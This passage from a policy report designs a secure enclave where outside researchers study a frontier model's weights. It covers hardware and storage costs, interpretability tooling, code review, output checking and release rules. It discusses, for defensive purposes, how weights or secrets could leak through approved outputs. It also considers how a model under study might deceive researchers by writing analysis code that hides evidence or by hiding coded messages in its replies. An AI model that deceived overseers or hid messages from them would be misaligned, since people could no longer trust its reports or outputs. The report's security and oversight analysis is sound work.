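
A running model also needs working memory, for instance to store data about the text it has processed so far. *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of how much to allow. It describes a German pilot project, a shared cluster for interpretability research at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences. The project used five GPUs of 48 gigabytes each for a model with 70.6 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up 141 gigabytes and would fit on three of these GPUs. The five had 240 gigabytes in total, or 1.7 times the size of the weights. With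 the same margin, the example model would need 3.4 terabytes.

Full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight. The weight and its gradient take two bytes each. The optimiser, the procedure that calculates how far to move each weight, usually keeps a more precise four-byte copy of the weight and two four-byte running averages based on past gradients. The total for the example model is 16 terabytes, not counting working memory.

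| Task | Memory | B200s needed | B300s needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading the weights | 2 terabytes | 11 | 7 |
| Running the model with the German project's margin | 3.4 terabytes | 18 | 12 |
| Full fine-tuning, without working memory | 16 terabytes | 84 | 56 |

Accelerators usually come in servers of eight, so an enclave would probably install 16 B300s or 24 B200s for ordinary work.

Most of the research that justifies an enclave would fit on these machines. A gradient-based search for failures needs gradients for the input but not for each weight, so it avoids the optimiser's extra memory. It must still store some activations from every layer, which for the example model take at least 4 megabytes per token, or 40 gigabytes for an input of 10,000 tokens. Researchers can also fine-tune a model by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones fixed. If the added weights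 equalled 1 per cent of the model, they would need about 160 gigabytes.

### How much storage?

Recording one layer's activations takes

tokens × width × bytes per value,

where the width is the number of values the layer passes on. With two bytes per value, a billion tokens take up 40 terabytes at the example model's width of 20,000, or 33 terabytes at a width of 16,384. Recording all 100 layers at the larger width would take 4 petabytes (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes).

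The most useful check on this estimate comes from *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), for which Google DeepMind trained more than 400 sparse autoencoders on its open-weight Gemma 2 models. Storing activations for 8 billion tokens from one place in the 9-billion-parameter model took about 100 tebibytes (110 terabytes). The formula gives a similar figure, 115 terabytes, based on the model's width of 3,584 and the four bytes the team used per value.

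The check also suggests that a billion tokens may be too few. The team trained each autoencoder on between 4 and 16 billion tokens, using the most for those with about a million features. At 16 billion tokens, the activations from one layer of the example model would fill 640 terabytes. At a width of 20,000, an autoencoder with a million features would have about 40 billion parameters, so training it would take another 640 gigabytes of accelerator memory.

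Training autoencoders for a whole model takes far more storage and computing power. Gemma Scope saved about 20 pebibytes of activations and used about 15 per cent of the computing power that had trained Gemma 2 9B (Google DeepMind, 2024). Its successor, Gemma Scope 2, stored about 110 petabytes (Google DeepMind, 2025). The largest model it covered had 27 billion parameters, and the example model is 37 times larger. A visiting group could study a few of the example model's layers, but a complete set of autoencoders would be a project for the developer.

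Tools that follow a computation from layer to layer are even harder to scale. In the simplest design, the amount of calculation grows with the square of the number of layers, because each layer's features can affect every later layer. A model with 100 layers has 5,050 pairs of layers to account for, counting each layer paired with itself. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) used software that made the calculation grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers, but they trained tools that connect all the layers only for their two smallest models, which have a billion parameters or fewer.

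Storing activations takes more disk space than recomputing them whenever they are needed, but Lieberum and colleagues found that storing them for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. The disks have to be fast, since training one autoencoder on the 9-billion-parameter model required more than a gibibyte of data per second. An enclave that releases data at 50 kilobits per second could not supply disks outside the building at that speed, so the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* suggests placing systems that need large amounts of data inside the weight enclave.

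Smaller projects are much cheaper. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports spending about $7,000 on computing. The project recorded activations on two H100s, Nvidia's older 80-gigabyte chips, and stored 414 gigabytes of datasets and activations for less than $10 a month. In *Circuit Insights* (2025), one A100 took about five hours to process 24 million tokens. The project stored only the active features from existing dictionaries. These features took about 12 gigabytes per layer, or 500 bytes per token. The example model's raw activations take 40 kilobytes per token, so an enclave that already had a good feature dictionary could save later visitors a lot of storage.

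Time can be a tighter limit than money. The experiments in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) used three H100s for the larger models and about 3 terabytes of storage. Generating text and recording activations took several weeks to months, largely because saving the activations slowed generation. A researcher with a three-month place in an enclave could spend most of that time waiting for a similar job to finish.

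### What would the machines cost?

On 1 October 2026 the cloud company Nebius raised its prices to $8.50 an hour for a B200 GPU and $9.50 for a B300, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. By 28 November the implied market prices were $9.52 and $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

At these prices, 16 B300s would cost $152 to $174 an hour, or about $111,000 to $127,000 for a month of constant use. B200s would cost more, $204 to $228 an hour, because each has less memory and the enclave would need 24 of them.

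The cost of an experiment depends mostly on how much text the model processes. A model that uses all its weights for every token performs about two operations per weight, so the example model needs 2 × 10¹² operations per token. If each B300 performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, under half its advertised peak, 16 of them would process a billion tokens in about 35 hours, at a cost of $5,300 to $6,000. Processing 16 billion tokens for a large autoencoder would take 23 days and cost $84,000 to $96,000. A lie-detecting probe would cost far less, because the same B300s could process its 3,000 replies in about six minutes if the replies were already written and averaged 1,000 tokens.

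Quoted prices vary widely. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) gives a median of only $5.45 an hour for the newest generation, but that group includes much cheaper chips. The consultancy IntuitionLabs gives a range of $6.88 to $14.24 per GPU-hour for Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Buyers may also pay less than the advertised price. In mid-October, completed H100 rentals averaged $2.74 an hour on one index, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026).

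Any budget could also be out of date within months. The price of renting a B200 GPU rose 120 per cent between January and the autumn of 2026, according to Andreessen Horowitz figures cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes clusters as hard to find for rent.

An enclave's machines have to stand inside its guarded building, so it could not rent them in an ordinary cloud. A rack with 72 accelerators of the B300's generation would cost $3 million to $5 million to buy, according to estimates collected by IntuitionLabs. Installing the rack might bring the total to $5.7 million, and running it might cost $240,000 to $410,000 a year. These are rough figures from secondary sources. The rack would have 20.7 terabytes of memory, enough for full fine-tuning of the example model. Renting 72 B300s for a full year would cost $6.0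 million to $6.8 million, so buying makes sense only if researchers keep the rack busy or the enclave uses it for several years.

### The software inside

The developer's own serving code would probably have to run the model. This code divides the weights among the accelerators and passes intermediate results between them, and it may depend on features that no public program supports. Developers write it to produce text quickly, but interpretability researchers need to stop the calculation partway through.

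Researchers use hooks, small functions attached to a model's layer, to read or replace the layer's output. In activation patching, for instance, a researcher copies an activation from one run into another and checks whether the answer changes. TransformerLens, a widely used library, provides ready-made hooks for many open models.

*Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that interpretability and steering methods have been largely incompatible with realistic multi-GPU use for models above 10 billion parameters. It proposes recording selected layers while the model generates text normally, then interpreting the recordings afterwards. Heithoff and colleagues ran a 70-billion-parameter model across several GPUs, but it sometimes crashed when the experiments used shared weights. An enclave's engineers should expect to spend time making the two kinds of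 software work together before the first visitor arrives.

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes one promising design. A researcher uses the NNsight software to specify which activations to read or change. The software turns this into an "intervention graph", which a separate system runs on the model. The design is meant for remote use, but it could also help inside an enclave. The company could keep its serving code hidden, and staff might find a list of planned interventions easier to check than an arbitrary program.

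Ordinary research software is also designed for computers with an internet connection. For example, according to Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* page, users should install SAELens, a library for sparse autoencoders, from a public package index and then download the autoencoders. Both steps would fail on an isolated network. The enclave needs a mirror, which is a local copy of the packages researchers use and all their dependencies. Staff would download the packages outside the enclave, screen them and carry them in.

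A missing package could delay a visitor by days. To prevent this, the enclave could publish the exact contents of its package mirror and offer the same software for use at home. Researchers would then find missing packages when they tested their code on a stand-in model, while there was still time to add them.

Most AI coding assistants run on their makers' servers, which a terminal in an isolated building can't reach. The enclave could install an open-weight assistant on its own machines. A 70-billion-parameter model would fit on a single B300, although the best open models are much larger. Using the example model as the assistant would save hardware, but it would be a poor choice for a researcher who suspects that model of deception, because if she were right, it could write analysis code that hid the evidence. The assistant's logs would also record the researcher's ideas and mistakes,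 so the company whose model she is studying should not be able to read them.

### Why researchers need architecture details

A researcher has to know where in a model to attach a hook. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) shows that this varies even among open models. Its experiments used TransformerLens for a Qwen model with 28 layers and a width of 3,584, and for a Llama model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096. A larger DeepSeek model, with 64 layers and a width of 5,120, needed hooks placed directly in its code. Before each experiment, the project also checked things such as whether the same input gave the same result twice.

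To steer the example model at a layer two-thirds of the way through, the researcher must know how many layers it has and how wide they are. She must also know whether the hook reads a layer's output before or after the model rescales it, because the same numbers would have a different effect in each place. If the model sends different tokens through different groups of weights, she needs to know that too, or she may attach her hook to a part the model skipped.

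Companies regard some of these facts as secrets. Charnock and colleagues give a model's hidden dimensions as an example of sensitive intellectual property, and Anthropic's terms for METR put at least some architecture details off limits. An internal tool with commands such as "read layer 67" would still reveal the hidden dimension, because anyone who receives an activation can count its values. The tool would also have to disclose any details that change what the numbers mean, because the researcher might otherwise misread her results.

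The company only has to tell each visitor what her work requires. To train a probe on one layer, a researcher needs the layer's width and a clear description of where the activations come from. A researcher tracing a computation through the whole model needs to know most of the architecture, and the company should disclose it before her visit so that she can write her code.

### What happens if staff must approve all code?

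The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* lets only tested and signed code run in weight enclaves, so it bans interactive coding there. The signature lets the machines block any program that staff have not approved. The rule protects against malicious code running next to the weights, but it conflicts with how interpretability researchers usually work, which is to write a few lines, look at the result and change the next few lines.

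A researcher testing a steering method might make 20 changes in a day. If each change had to wait two hours for approval, she would make about four in an eight-hour day, and the same work would take a week. If each approval took a full day, the work would take a month.

In Heithoff and colleagues' pilot, the 16 participants sent more than 700 requests on the busiest day. If a reviewer needed ten minutes for each, checking them would take about 117 hours, or a full working day for 15 people. This is probably an overestimate, because many requests may have repeated the same code with different inputs, but a small security team still could not review every run.

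A better approach is to sign a set of tools in advance and let researchers change the settings freely. For example, one tool could add any list of numbers at any layer, and another could compute gradients for any score from an approved list. Researchers could then try hundreds of combinations without another review. However, they often come to try new methods, and any method the tools did not cover would still need approval.

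The SL5 draft warns that even with signed tools, an attacker could extract data by combining operations that staff had approved separately. It leaves open whether checks against this are feasible for interpretability work.

The draft lets AI-written experiments run outside the weight enclave without full human review, provided they run in confined machines and have no direct access to the protected weights. A research enclave could also allow such experiments on a visitor's separate copy of the model, relying on the hardware limit on outgoing data to prevent theft. This would weaken one layer of protection, but requiring full review might make much exploratory work too slow to be worth doing in the room.

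### Who could supply the machines?

The developer is the easiest supplier because it already has suitable accelerators, working software and engineers who understand the model, and it would not have to send the weights anywhere. But it could also watch the experiments, delay a critic's jobs or reclaim the machines when its own teams needed them. With rents rising so quickly, it would have a commercial reason to reclaim them even if it welcomed the research.

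A national institute could buy its own machines, give researchers a fixed share of machine time, and host models from several companies. But it would need each company's serving code and help from that company's engineers to install it. Code written for one type of accelerator may need changes to run on another. The institute could therefore choose projects independently of the developers, but would still rely on them for technical support.

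Public supercomputers have plenty of computing power, and OpenAI's arrangement with Los Alamos shows that a company may allow its weights on one. But the way these machines are usually run is a poor fit for this work. When Heithoff and colleagues moved part of their system to a university supercomputer, its security rules blocked their software containers (packages that hold a program and everything it needs). Their own service ran continuously, so they also had to adapt to sessions with fixed time limits. Loading the example model from disk at 1 gigabyte per second would take 33 minutes at the start of every session. The university's eight accelerators had 192 gigabytes of memory each, and the total of 1.5 terabytes is too little for the example model.

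A supercomputer centre would have to set aside machines permanently and separate them from its other users. It would then be running an enclave on its premises, with the advantage of already having the power, cooling and specialist staff.

A shared international cluster would spread the cost. The German pilot, a small precedent, gave 16 researchers from seven European countries free access for about six weeks in 2025, after receiving 29 applications. They rated the system 4.0 out of 5 for intuitiveness and 4.2 for ease of use. But its models were public, so the pilot didn't have to protect them from participants or isolate them from one another. A company might refuse to place its weights next to a competitor's unless each model had separate machines, which would reduce the savings.

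For a first trial, it seems most practical to have an independent operator control the developer's machines, an arrangement similar to the one at Huawei's centre in Banbury. If several companies took part, a national institute with its own hardware could more easily treat them equally.

### Staff and queues

A small team can run a shared cluster for public models. The German project, for example, was part of a master's programme. An enclave needs more people, including guards, escorts and staff to maintain the machines, keep the package mirror current, review new code and help visitors with the model's software. Helping visitors requires detailed knowledge of the model, so one of the company's engineers, or someone they had trained, would probably do it.

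Charnock and colleagues warn that outside evaluations can strain a company's staff, and suggest a dedicated liaison to coordinate the evaluations. In an enclave, the liaison could answer technical questions without learning what each visitor had found. Visitors should still be able to ask a technician who doesn't work for the company, because a question about one layer can reveal where a researcher thinks the problem is.

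When several groups share the machines, waiting times rise steeply as the cluster fills up. In a simple queue with random arrivals and widely varying job lengths, the average wait is

*S* × *u* / (1 − *u*),

where *S* is the average length of a job and *u* is the share of time the machines are busy. With two-hour jobs, the average wait is two hours if the machines are busy half the time, eight hours at 80 per cent and 38 hours at 95 per cent. An enclave that kept its expensive accelerators almost fully occupied would waste its visitors' time.

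The German cluster took requests in order of arrival, and use peaked in the last week of the project. In an enclave, the same rule could make a six-minute probe experiment wait behind a 23-day autoencoder job. Reserving one copy of the model for short jobs during the day would avoid this.

Several researchers can share one copy of a model if they only read or steer its activations, because any changes to the activations disappear after each run. Anyone who changes the weights needs a separate copy. Heithoff and colleagues could not let different models share a GPU, so some memory stayed idle while other users waited.

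### Keeping old versions

An enclave needs to keep old versions of a model so that researchers can answer referees and others can replicate their results. Charnock and colleagues add that stable access makes it harder for a company to report only its best test runs.

Storing old versions of a model takes relatively little space. Ten copies of the example model would take up 20 terabytes, half of what is needed to store one layer's activations for a billion tokens. The enclave could keep the old versions encrypted and offline, though each would be another copy to protect.

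Keeping an old version usable is harder. Besides the software and its settings, the enclave might have to preserve some of the original hardware, because different chips can round numbers slightly differently. Before a visitor leaves, staff could rerun her main experiment from a clean start and save the result. If a later run gave a different result, they could check whether the software had changed before questioning her method.

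Tools trained on one version of a model may also need work before they can be used on the next. McDougall and colleagues adapted autoencoders from Google's base models to the chat versions by training them further, which was faster than training new ones. An enclave could do the same after a modest model update, but it would have to test the adapted autoencoder before relying on it. A new model with a different width would need a new autoencoder.

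## What may researchers take out, and who checks it?

Researchers visiting an enclave need to take some of their work out. England's Department for Education lists the usual reasons for removing results from the Office for National Statistics' Secure Research Service as continuing the work elsewhere, showing it to colleagues or funders, and publishing it. Statistical offices have long checked tables for release, but they have much less experience checking trained models, which are closer to what an AI researcher would produce.

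### How a checker reads a table

A published average can reveal someone's income if it covers very few people. Checkers therefore set a minimum cell count, the smallest number of people or firms that a figure may describe. Statistics Denmark's *Output checking* gives 10 as a rule of thumb. The invented incomes below come from a course by Safe Researcher Training (2025).

| Figure | Degree | College | School or none | All levels |
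|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in Hobbiton | 9 | 11 | 13 | |
| People in Bywater | 22 | 29 | 30 | |
| Mean income in Hobbiton | £62,384 | £42,367 | £16,017 | £37,446 |
| Mean income in Bywater | £98,836 | £28,323 | £12,274 | £41,531 |
| Mean income in both towns | £88,253 | £32,185 | £13,406 | |

With a minimum group size of 10, the checker has to hide the mean for Hobbiton's nine graduates, but a reader could easily recover it to within £1. The two towns' 31 graduates earned 31 × £88,253 in total, and Bywater's 22 earned 22 × £98,836. The difference is £561,451, or an average of £62,383 for the nine.

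Hiding the count as well doesn't help. The mean for all graduates and the mean for all of Hobbiton give the reader two equations with two unknowns, and the solution is again nine people earning about £62,384. The checker has to hide further figures. Linehan and Dineen's *CSO Best Practice for Statistical Disclosure Control of Tabular Data* calls this secondary suppression. Redesigning the table is often simpler. If graduates and people with a college education shared a column, the smallest cell would contain 13 people and the checker could release everything.

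A cell can also have enough members and still reveal roughly what one of them contributed. Suppose 12 firms have a combined turnover of £100 million. The largest accounts for £80 million, the next two for £12 million and £5 million, and the other nine for £3 million together. The second-largest firm can subtract its own turnover from the published total and learn that the largest has at most £88 million, which is only 10 per cent too high.

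Dominance rules are meant to catch such cases. In one version described by Preen and colleagues, the checker sets aside the three largest firms and checks whether the other firms' combined value is at least a chosen percentage of the largest firm's. Here it is less than 4 per cent of the largest firm's value, so the total would fail a 10 per cent rule. Another version limits how much of the total can come from the few largest firms.

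Regression results are usually safer because each coefficient depends on the whole sample. Checkers mainly make sure that the sample has more people than the regression has coefficients, typically at least 10 more, because a regression with as many coefficients as people could reproduce everyone's data exactly.

### Fixed rules or judgement?

Under the fixed rule in UK LLC's *Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)*, reviewers for its secure research service reject any table, chart or text that contains a count below 10, including zero, and the researcher has to resubmit it. A zero can be revealing, for instance if it shows that nobody in a district earned more than a certain amount. It can also be harmless, as in Preen and colleagues' example of a table showing that nobody born without a particular organ developed cancer of that organ.

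Other services treat the minimum as a default that checkers can override. Ritchie (2022), in *10 is the safest number that there's ever been*, contrasts this approach with a hard limit. A researcher who wants an exception has to show that the result is safe and important and that the case is unusual, and the checker makes the final decision. This lets researchers take out more useful results, but researchers and checkers both need training, and two checkers may disagree.

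Statistics Denmark notes that a checker can mistakenly release unsafe results or block safe ones. A strict rule releases fewer unsafe results but blocks more safe ones. Its guidance therefore uses simple rules to identify results that are clearly safe, and leaves the rest to judgement. An AI enclave could do the same, but it would have to count blocking a safe result as a failure, because a company may want to block results for reasons unrelated to security.

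Output checking has a good record for ordinary statistics. ADRN, a British network for research on government records, reported very few problems over many years. The main drawback is delay. In an undated notice, ONS's *Service updates* asked researchers to allow at least 10 working days for a request and reported a recent average closer to 15.

### Letting software do the routine checks

The SACRO project's toolkit, by Preen and colleagues, does part of the checking as soon as a researcher creates a result. She adds the prefix "acro" to her usual command for a table or regression. The software runs the command, applies the facility's thresholds and immediately shows her whether the result passes, fails or needs review. She can hide or round the problem figures, or explain why she wants an exception. The checker then sees the result, the reasons for any warning and her explanation on one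 screen.

A "pass" means only that the result has met minimum tests. The toolkit doesn't compare a table with earlier ones, so it would miss the risk when two tables are each safe alone but together reveal a person's income. Preen and colleagues left this check out partly because facilities often have no clear rules for it. Even so, services that hold health records in Scotland and Wales are among those adopting the toolkit.

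### Why trained models defeated manual review

Trained models are harder to check than tables, because a checker cannot tell from a list of a million numbers what a model has retained. Some kinds of model store part of their training data to work. A support vector machine, for example, classifies a new case by comparing it with selected people's records from the training data, so the saved file contains those records. Jefferson and colleagues point out that a researcher may not know this, and that a dishonest one could hide far more data in a large model file than in a table.

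Someone outside can also extract information from a model by using it. The British project GRAIMATTER demonstrated this for its report, DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022). In its example, an attacker knows that a member of parliament is 62, smokes, and has diabetes and asthma. The attacker queries a medical model many times and learns the MP is very probably overweight and has slightly high blood pressure. The project found no real data breach caused by a trained model, but noted that such models were still new in health research.

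GRAIMATTER recommended that staff hold back some of the data from the researcher and use it to attack the finished model before release. They should also read the training code, accept only approved file types, and check that the model is much smaller than its training data, so it cannot contain a full copy. Average attack results are not enough, because a model can reveal a few people's data even when most people's data is safe. If a model seems too risky to release, the facility can keep it on a secure server and let outsiders send it a limited number of queries.

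*Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022) describes SACRO-ML, software that Smith, Preen and colleagues built to run several of these checks. Before training, it warns researchers about risky settings, such as the minimum group size in a decision tree. A decision tree sorts people into ever smaller groups, and the usual default allows a group of one. The facility can set a higher minimum in a file that researchers cannot edit.

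After a model is trained, SACRO-ML runs a membership inference attack, which tries to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. One version estimates the worst case by giving the attacker more information than a real attacker would have. The software then produces a report for the checker. Interpreting the report still takes expertise, and *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* calls this kind of checking "very much a specialist activity".

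### When a failed attack proves little

*Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, November 2026) is about airlocks, the reviews that every result must pass before it leaves a secure facility. The European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines of July 2026 call for testing before an organisation treats data or an AI model as anonymous, and the paper objects that they do not explain how to tell whether a test is any good. If a test attack on a model fails, the model may be safe, or the attack may have been too weak.

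They illustrate this with a test that wrongly flags one record in 1,000. If staff apply it to 1,000 training records, they should expect about one flag even if the model reveals nothing. Four or more flags would occur by chance in only 1.9 per cent of such tests, so staff could reasonably treat four as a warning. But the model would have to expose about seven people for staff to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least four flags, even if the test finds everyone who is exposed. If it finds only one in ten, the model would have to expose 68, so a test that gives no warning could miss dozens of exposed people.

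Brännvall and colleagues want facilities to measure a test's detection limit in advance, on cases with known answers. They distinguish formal evidence, which is a mathematical guarantee that holds against any attacker, from empirical evidence, which comes from attacks, and indirect evidence, which comes from documents about how the model was built. Findata, the Finnish authority for health and social data, relies partly on indirect evidence, since anyone who wants to export a model must answer 28 questions about it. The paper is a position paper with no new experiments, but its arithmetic is easy to check and applies to any airlock.

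### From personal records to a secret model

An AI enclave cannot simply adopt these tests. The European guidelines describe comparing a result made with a person's records to one made without them. If both support the same inference about that person, the result has not disclosed that person's information. A researcher studying the example model cannot make this comparison, because everything she learns depends on the model. Her reviewers therefore have to decide which information about the model may leave the enclave.

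No source in this field sets out how they should do this, so the rest of this section is analysis and proposal, except where it cites a source.

Limiting the size of each release would make stealing the full weights through approved results very slow, even if the reviewers noticed nothing. The evidence for this is formal, because a file cannot carry more information than its size allows. If the enclave limits each release to 10 megabytes, copying the example model's 2 terabytes would take 200,000 releases. At 20 releases every working day, that would take 40 years, or 10 years if a thief first compressed the weights to a quarter of their size.

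Instead of copying the model itself, a thief could train an imitation on its answers, which would take less data. Brännvall and colleagues cite Anthropic's report of campaigns that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. At 4 kilobytes each, 16 million exchanges would total 64 gigabytes, or 6,400 releases of 10 megabytes. Opening customer accounts would be easier for a thief than taking answers out of the enclave, unless the enclave held an unreleased model or one without its usual filters.

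A size limit does not protect small secrets. The example model's number of layers and their width fit in a dozen characters, a prompt that defeats the safeguards might take a sentence, and a useful training method might take a paragraph. A steering vector, the list of numbers that a researcher adds to a layer's activations, takes up 32 kilobytes if it has 16,000 two-byte values. It would pass through the slow connection proposed earlier in about five seconds.

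These small files vary greatly in how much harm they could do. A steering vector works only for someone who can change the model's activations, so it is of little direct use to an ordinary customer. However, it reveals the layer's width and could save time for a thief who already has the weights. An effective attack prompt is more dangerous because anyone with an account can paste it in.

### What a checker could examine

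The table groups the main outputs by what a checker could learn about them. The last column gives a suggested default, which reviewers could override, as they do in statistical services that allow judgement.

| Output | What a checker could examine | What would remain unknown | Suggested default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charts and tables | The underlying numbers, their precision and any labels that reveal the architecture | Whether several charts together reveal a secret | Release after a short check |
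| Text | Every sentence | Whether an ordinary phrase is a hint to a competitor | Release after a short check |
| Code | Changes made since the researcher brought it in, long lists of numbers, and whether it runs on an open model | Whether its design reflects a secret method | Release after removing architecture details |
| Transcripts | Personal data, dangerous instructions and the total amount of text | Whether a passage repeats training data or contains a hidden message | Release a limited sample |
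| Feature descriptions | The labels and the example texts behind them | Whether a long list reveals what the company trained the model on | Release labels, with public texts as examples |
| Probes and steering vectors | File size, precision, and whether staff get the same numbers by rerunning the code | What else a skilled person could infer from the numbers | Release in rounded form, to a named team first |
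| Adapters | The same, plus the model's behaviour with the adapter attached | Behaviour that no test happens to trigger | Keep inside and release test results |
| Attack prompts | How often they work, on which models, and what harm they allow | Whether they will work on later models | Release the success rate and delay the prompt |

Staff should redraw charts from the underlying numbers, because an image can hide data in colour differences too small for a reviewer to see, while a table of 20 rounded percentages has very little room for a hidden message. A chart of probe accuracy that shows a point for every layer also reveals how many layers the model has. The researcher could instead show ten evenly spaced points, labelled by how far through the model they lie.

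Reviewers can reproduce a probe to check it, since they cannot read it directly. GRAIMATTER recommends keeping a copy of the software that produced an approved model. An enclave could go further by rerunning the researcher's approved code from the beginning and releasing its own result instead of her file. This would remove anything she had added to the file by hand. She could still hide information in the code or the training examples, so staff would have to check those first.

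Training often starts from a random seed, a number that determines all the later random choices. A dishonest researcher could also hide data by trying thousands of seeds until the probe's parameters happened to encode part of a secret. GRAIMATTER recommends that staff choose the seed for methods that add random noise, and the same rule would suit probes. Storing each of a probe's 30,000 parameters in one byte instead of four would also cut the space for hidden data from 120 kilobytes to 30, probably with little loss of accuracy.

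An adapter is a file of the weights added in fine-tuning. If it were 1 per cent of the example model's size, it would take up 20 gigabytes. Taking it out would require 2,000 releases, and it would not run without the original weights. Few researchers would have a good reason to take one home. They could publish the code and training data instead, and use the adapter again on a later visit.

Reviewers can read transcripts easily, but it is hard to judge whether they are safe to release. A reviewer cannot tell whether the model composed a paragraph or memorised it without searching the training data, which the company may not have supplied. A model that works against its users might also hide a coded message in its replies. Limiting the number of transcripts reduces both risks but does not remove them. For most papers, a few hundred examples and a table of scores would be enough.

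The enclave also needs a record of everything it has released about each model, across all projects. One researcher might publish the size of a single activation, from which a reader could calculate the layer's width, while another publishes the number of layers. SACRO does not compare outputs with one another, and GRAIMATTER left this problem out.

Released activations need a separate running total, because researchers could work out a layer's weights from enough pairs of its input vectors and the products of those vectors with the weight matrix. If the matrix has 20,000 columns, a limit of 200 pairs across all visitors would let them learn how it acts on at most 1 per cent of the independent input directions. The enclave could apply this limit automatically, much as SACRO applies a minimum cell count.

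### Testing the checkers

An enclave should measure its reviewers' detection limit, as Brännvall and colleagues recommend for re-identification tests. Staff who are not reviewers could hide a fragment of the weights or an architecture detail in some realistic outputs and count how many the reviewers catch. Reviewers who catch all of 100 planted leaks might still miss real ones, because reviewers who miss 3 per cent of leaks would get a perfect score about one time in 20. The test should also include harmless but unflattering findings, to measure how often reviewers block results they should release.

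Staffing needs depend mostly on the unusual files, which take the longest to check. Suppose 20 researchers each submit two outputs a week. If 32 of the 40 are charts and text that take 15 minutes each to check, and the other eight take four hours each, checking takes 40 hours a week. Automating all the routine checks would save only eight of those hours, or a fifth. Several facilities could share specialists to check the difficult files, as GRAIMATTER proposed for health data.

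### A security check is not a peer review

A reviewer who can remove dangerous details can also remove embarrassing ones. The rules should therefore let her consider only what someone could do with the information, not whether the research is fair, well written or good for the company.

Suppose the researcher writes that the example model "represents the statement as false at layer 67 of 100, yet asserts it in 12 per cent of replies". The company could reasonably ask her to replace the layer number with "about two-thirds of the way through the model", but it could not ask her to delete the 12 per cent figure or to call the behaviour rare. If it thought that figure was wrong, it could publish a reply.

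Sometimes the evidence for a finding is itself confidential. For example, a researcher might trace a model's behaviour to a training method that the company has never disclosed. Under the redaction terms METR agreed with Anthropic, Anthropic can withhold such evidence and METR can object publicly. An enclave could give readers more assurance by letting an independent expert repeat the analysis inside and report whether the withheld evidence supports the conclusion.

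### Who should decide?

**A company reviewer** knows best which details are secret. An outsider might not realise that an ordinary-looking ratio in a chart reveals how the company balanced its training data. But the company gains from blocking unfavourable results and bears little of the harm, so it is likely to block too much. Brännvall and colleagues see a similar conflict of interest when the provider of an AI system chooses the tests for it.

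**A government reviewer** would be better at recognising information that could help someone build a weapon or attack a network, partly because she can consult classified sources. She would know less about trade secrets. Her government might also use the model or want to promote its maker, and it could classify a finding that was merely awkward. Official control of releases does have a precedent in European health data law, which requires a public body to review each download so that only non-personal data leaves the secure environment.

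**An independent panel** has the least reason to suppress a result, but it also has the weakest technical knowledge of the model, so it would depend on others to point out the secrets. Its members would see confidential material and would need the same vetting as visitors. The panel would probably also be slower, and small fields have few experts without ties to the companies.

The best arrangement seems to be a panel that decides after hearing from the company and the government. A company engineer would mark the passages she objected to and give a reason from a short published list, such as weights, architecture, training methods or customer data. A government specialist would advise on dangerous capabilities. The panel would then release the output, ask for the smallest change that would remove the risk, or refuse. It would need to meet only for disputed outputs, since trained enclave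 staff could clear the rest.

The burden of proof should depend on the output. The company would have to show why a chart or passage was unsafe. The researcher would have to show why she needed to take out adapters or attack prompts, much as statistical researchers do when they ask for an exception.

### Deadlines and appeals

A company could suppress a finding just by reviewing it slowly. If the company replaces the example model after six months, a three-month review would last half the model's life. The enclave could allow five working days for charts and text and 15 for everything else, which is close to ONS's average. If the company missed the deadline, the panel would decide without it. As an exception, attack prompts should never leave automatically.

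A researcher whose request is refused should receive written reasons. If a full explanation would reveal the secret, she should at least be told which category applied. She should also be able to appeal to panel members who took no part in the first decision. Allowing 10 more working days for the appeal would bring the longest normal case to five weeks. The enclave could also publish how many outputs each company objected to, on what grounds, and how often the panel agreed. This would make it easy to identify a company that objected to every critical result.

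Separate rules for sharing and publishing could save time. Brännvall and colleagues distinguish results that go to a known recipient under comparable controls from those that anyone may obtain. An enclave could quickly release a probe to the researcher's own team under a confidentiality agreement, then review it more strictly before publication. But this means checking some outputs twice. An older ONS page listed separate clearances before and at publication. ONS has since moved to a single level of clearance to speed up the service, according to ADR UK's *New process at the ONS aims to speed up output clearance* (2024).

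### Delaying publication

Some findings are safe to publish only after a delay. Security researchers commonly give a software company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish the details. An enclave could withhold attack prompts for the same period, starting on the day the researcher reports the problem. She should still be free to publish immediately that the safeguards failed and how often, because customers and regulators may need to know before a repair is ready. If a prompt also worked on other companies' models, the enclave would have to warn those companies too.

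Only the panel should be able to extend the delay, because a company might otherwise keep renewing it. Each extension should last for a fixed period, and the panel should announce it publicly. For commercial secrets, the delay could end when the company discloses the detail itself or retires the model.

A software company can usually repair a flaw by changing a few lines of code. An AI developer may have no reliable way to make a model resist a whole class of attacks, so the prompt may still work when the 90 days end. The panel could then allow the researcher to describe the type of attack and its success rate but withhold the exact words. This would protect the public only if the description did not make the prompt easy to rediscover. The enclave could test that by giving the description to a second team and measuring how long they took to find a working prompt.

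## Where should an international enclave stand, and under whose law?

An enclave's rules on admission and release work only if the authorities with power over its building respect them. A court could order staff to hand over a researcher's notes before any panel has reviewed them, and a government could shut out foreign visitors overnight. An enclave with visitors from several countries has to satisfy at least two governments, the host country's and the one that regulates the developer.

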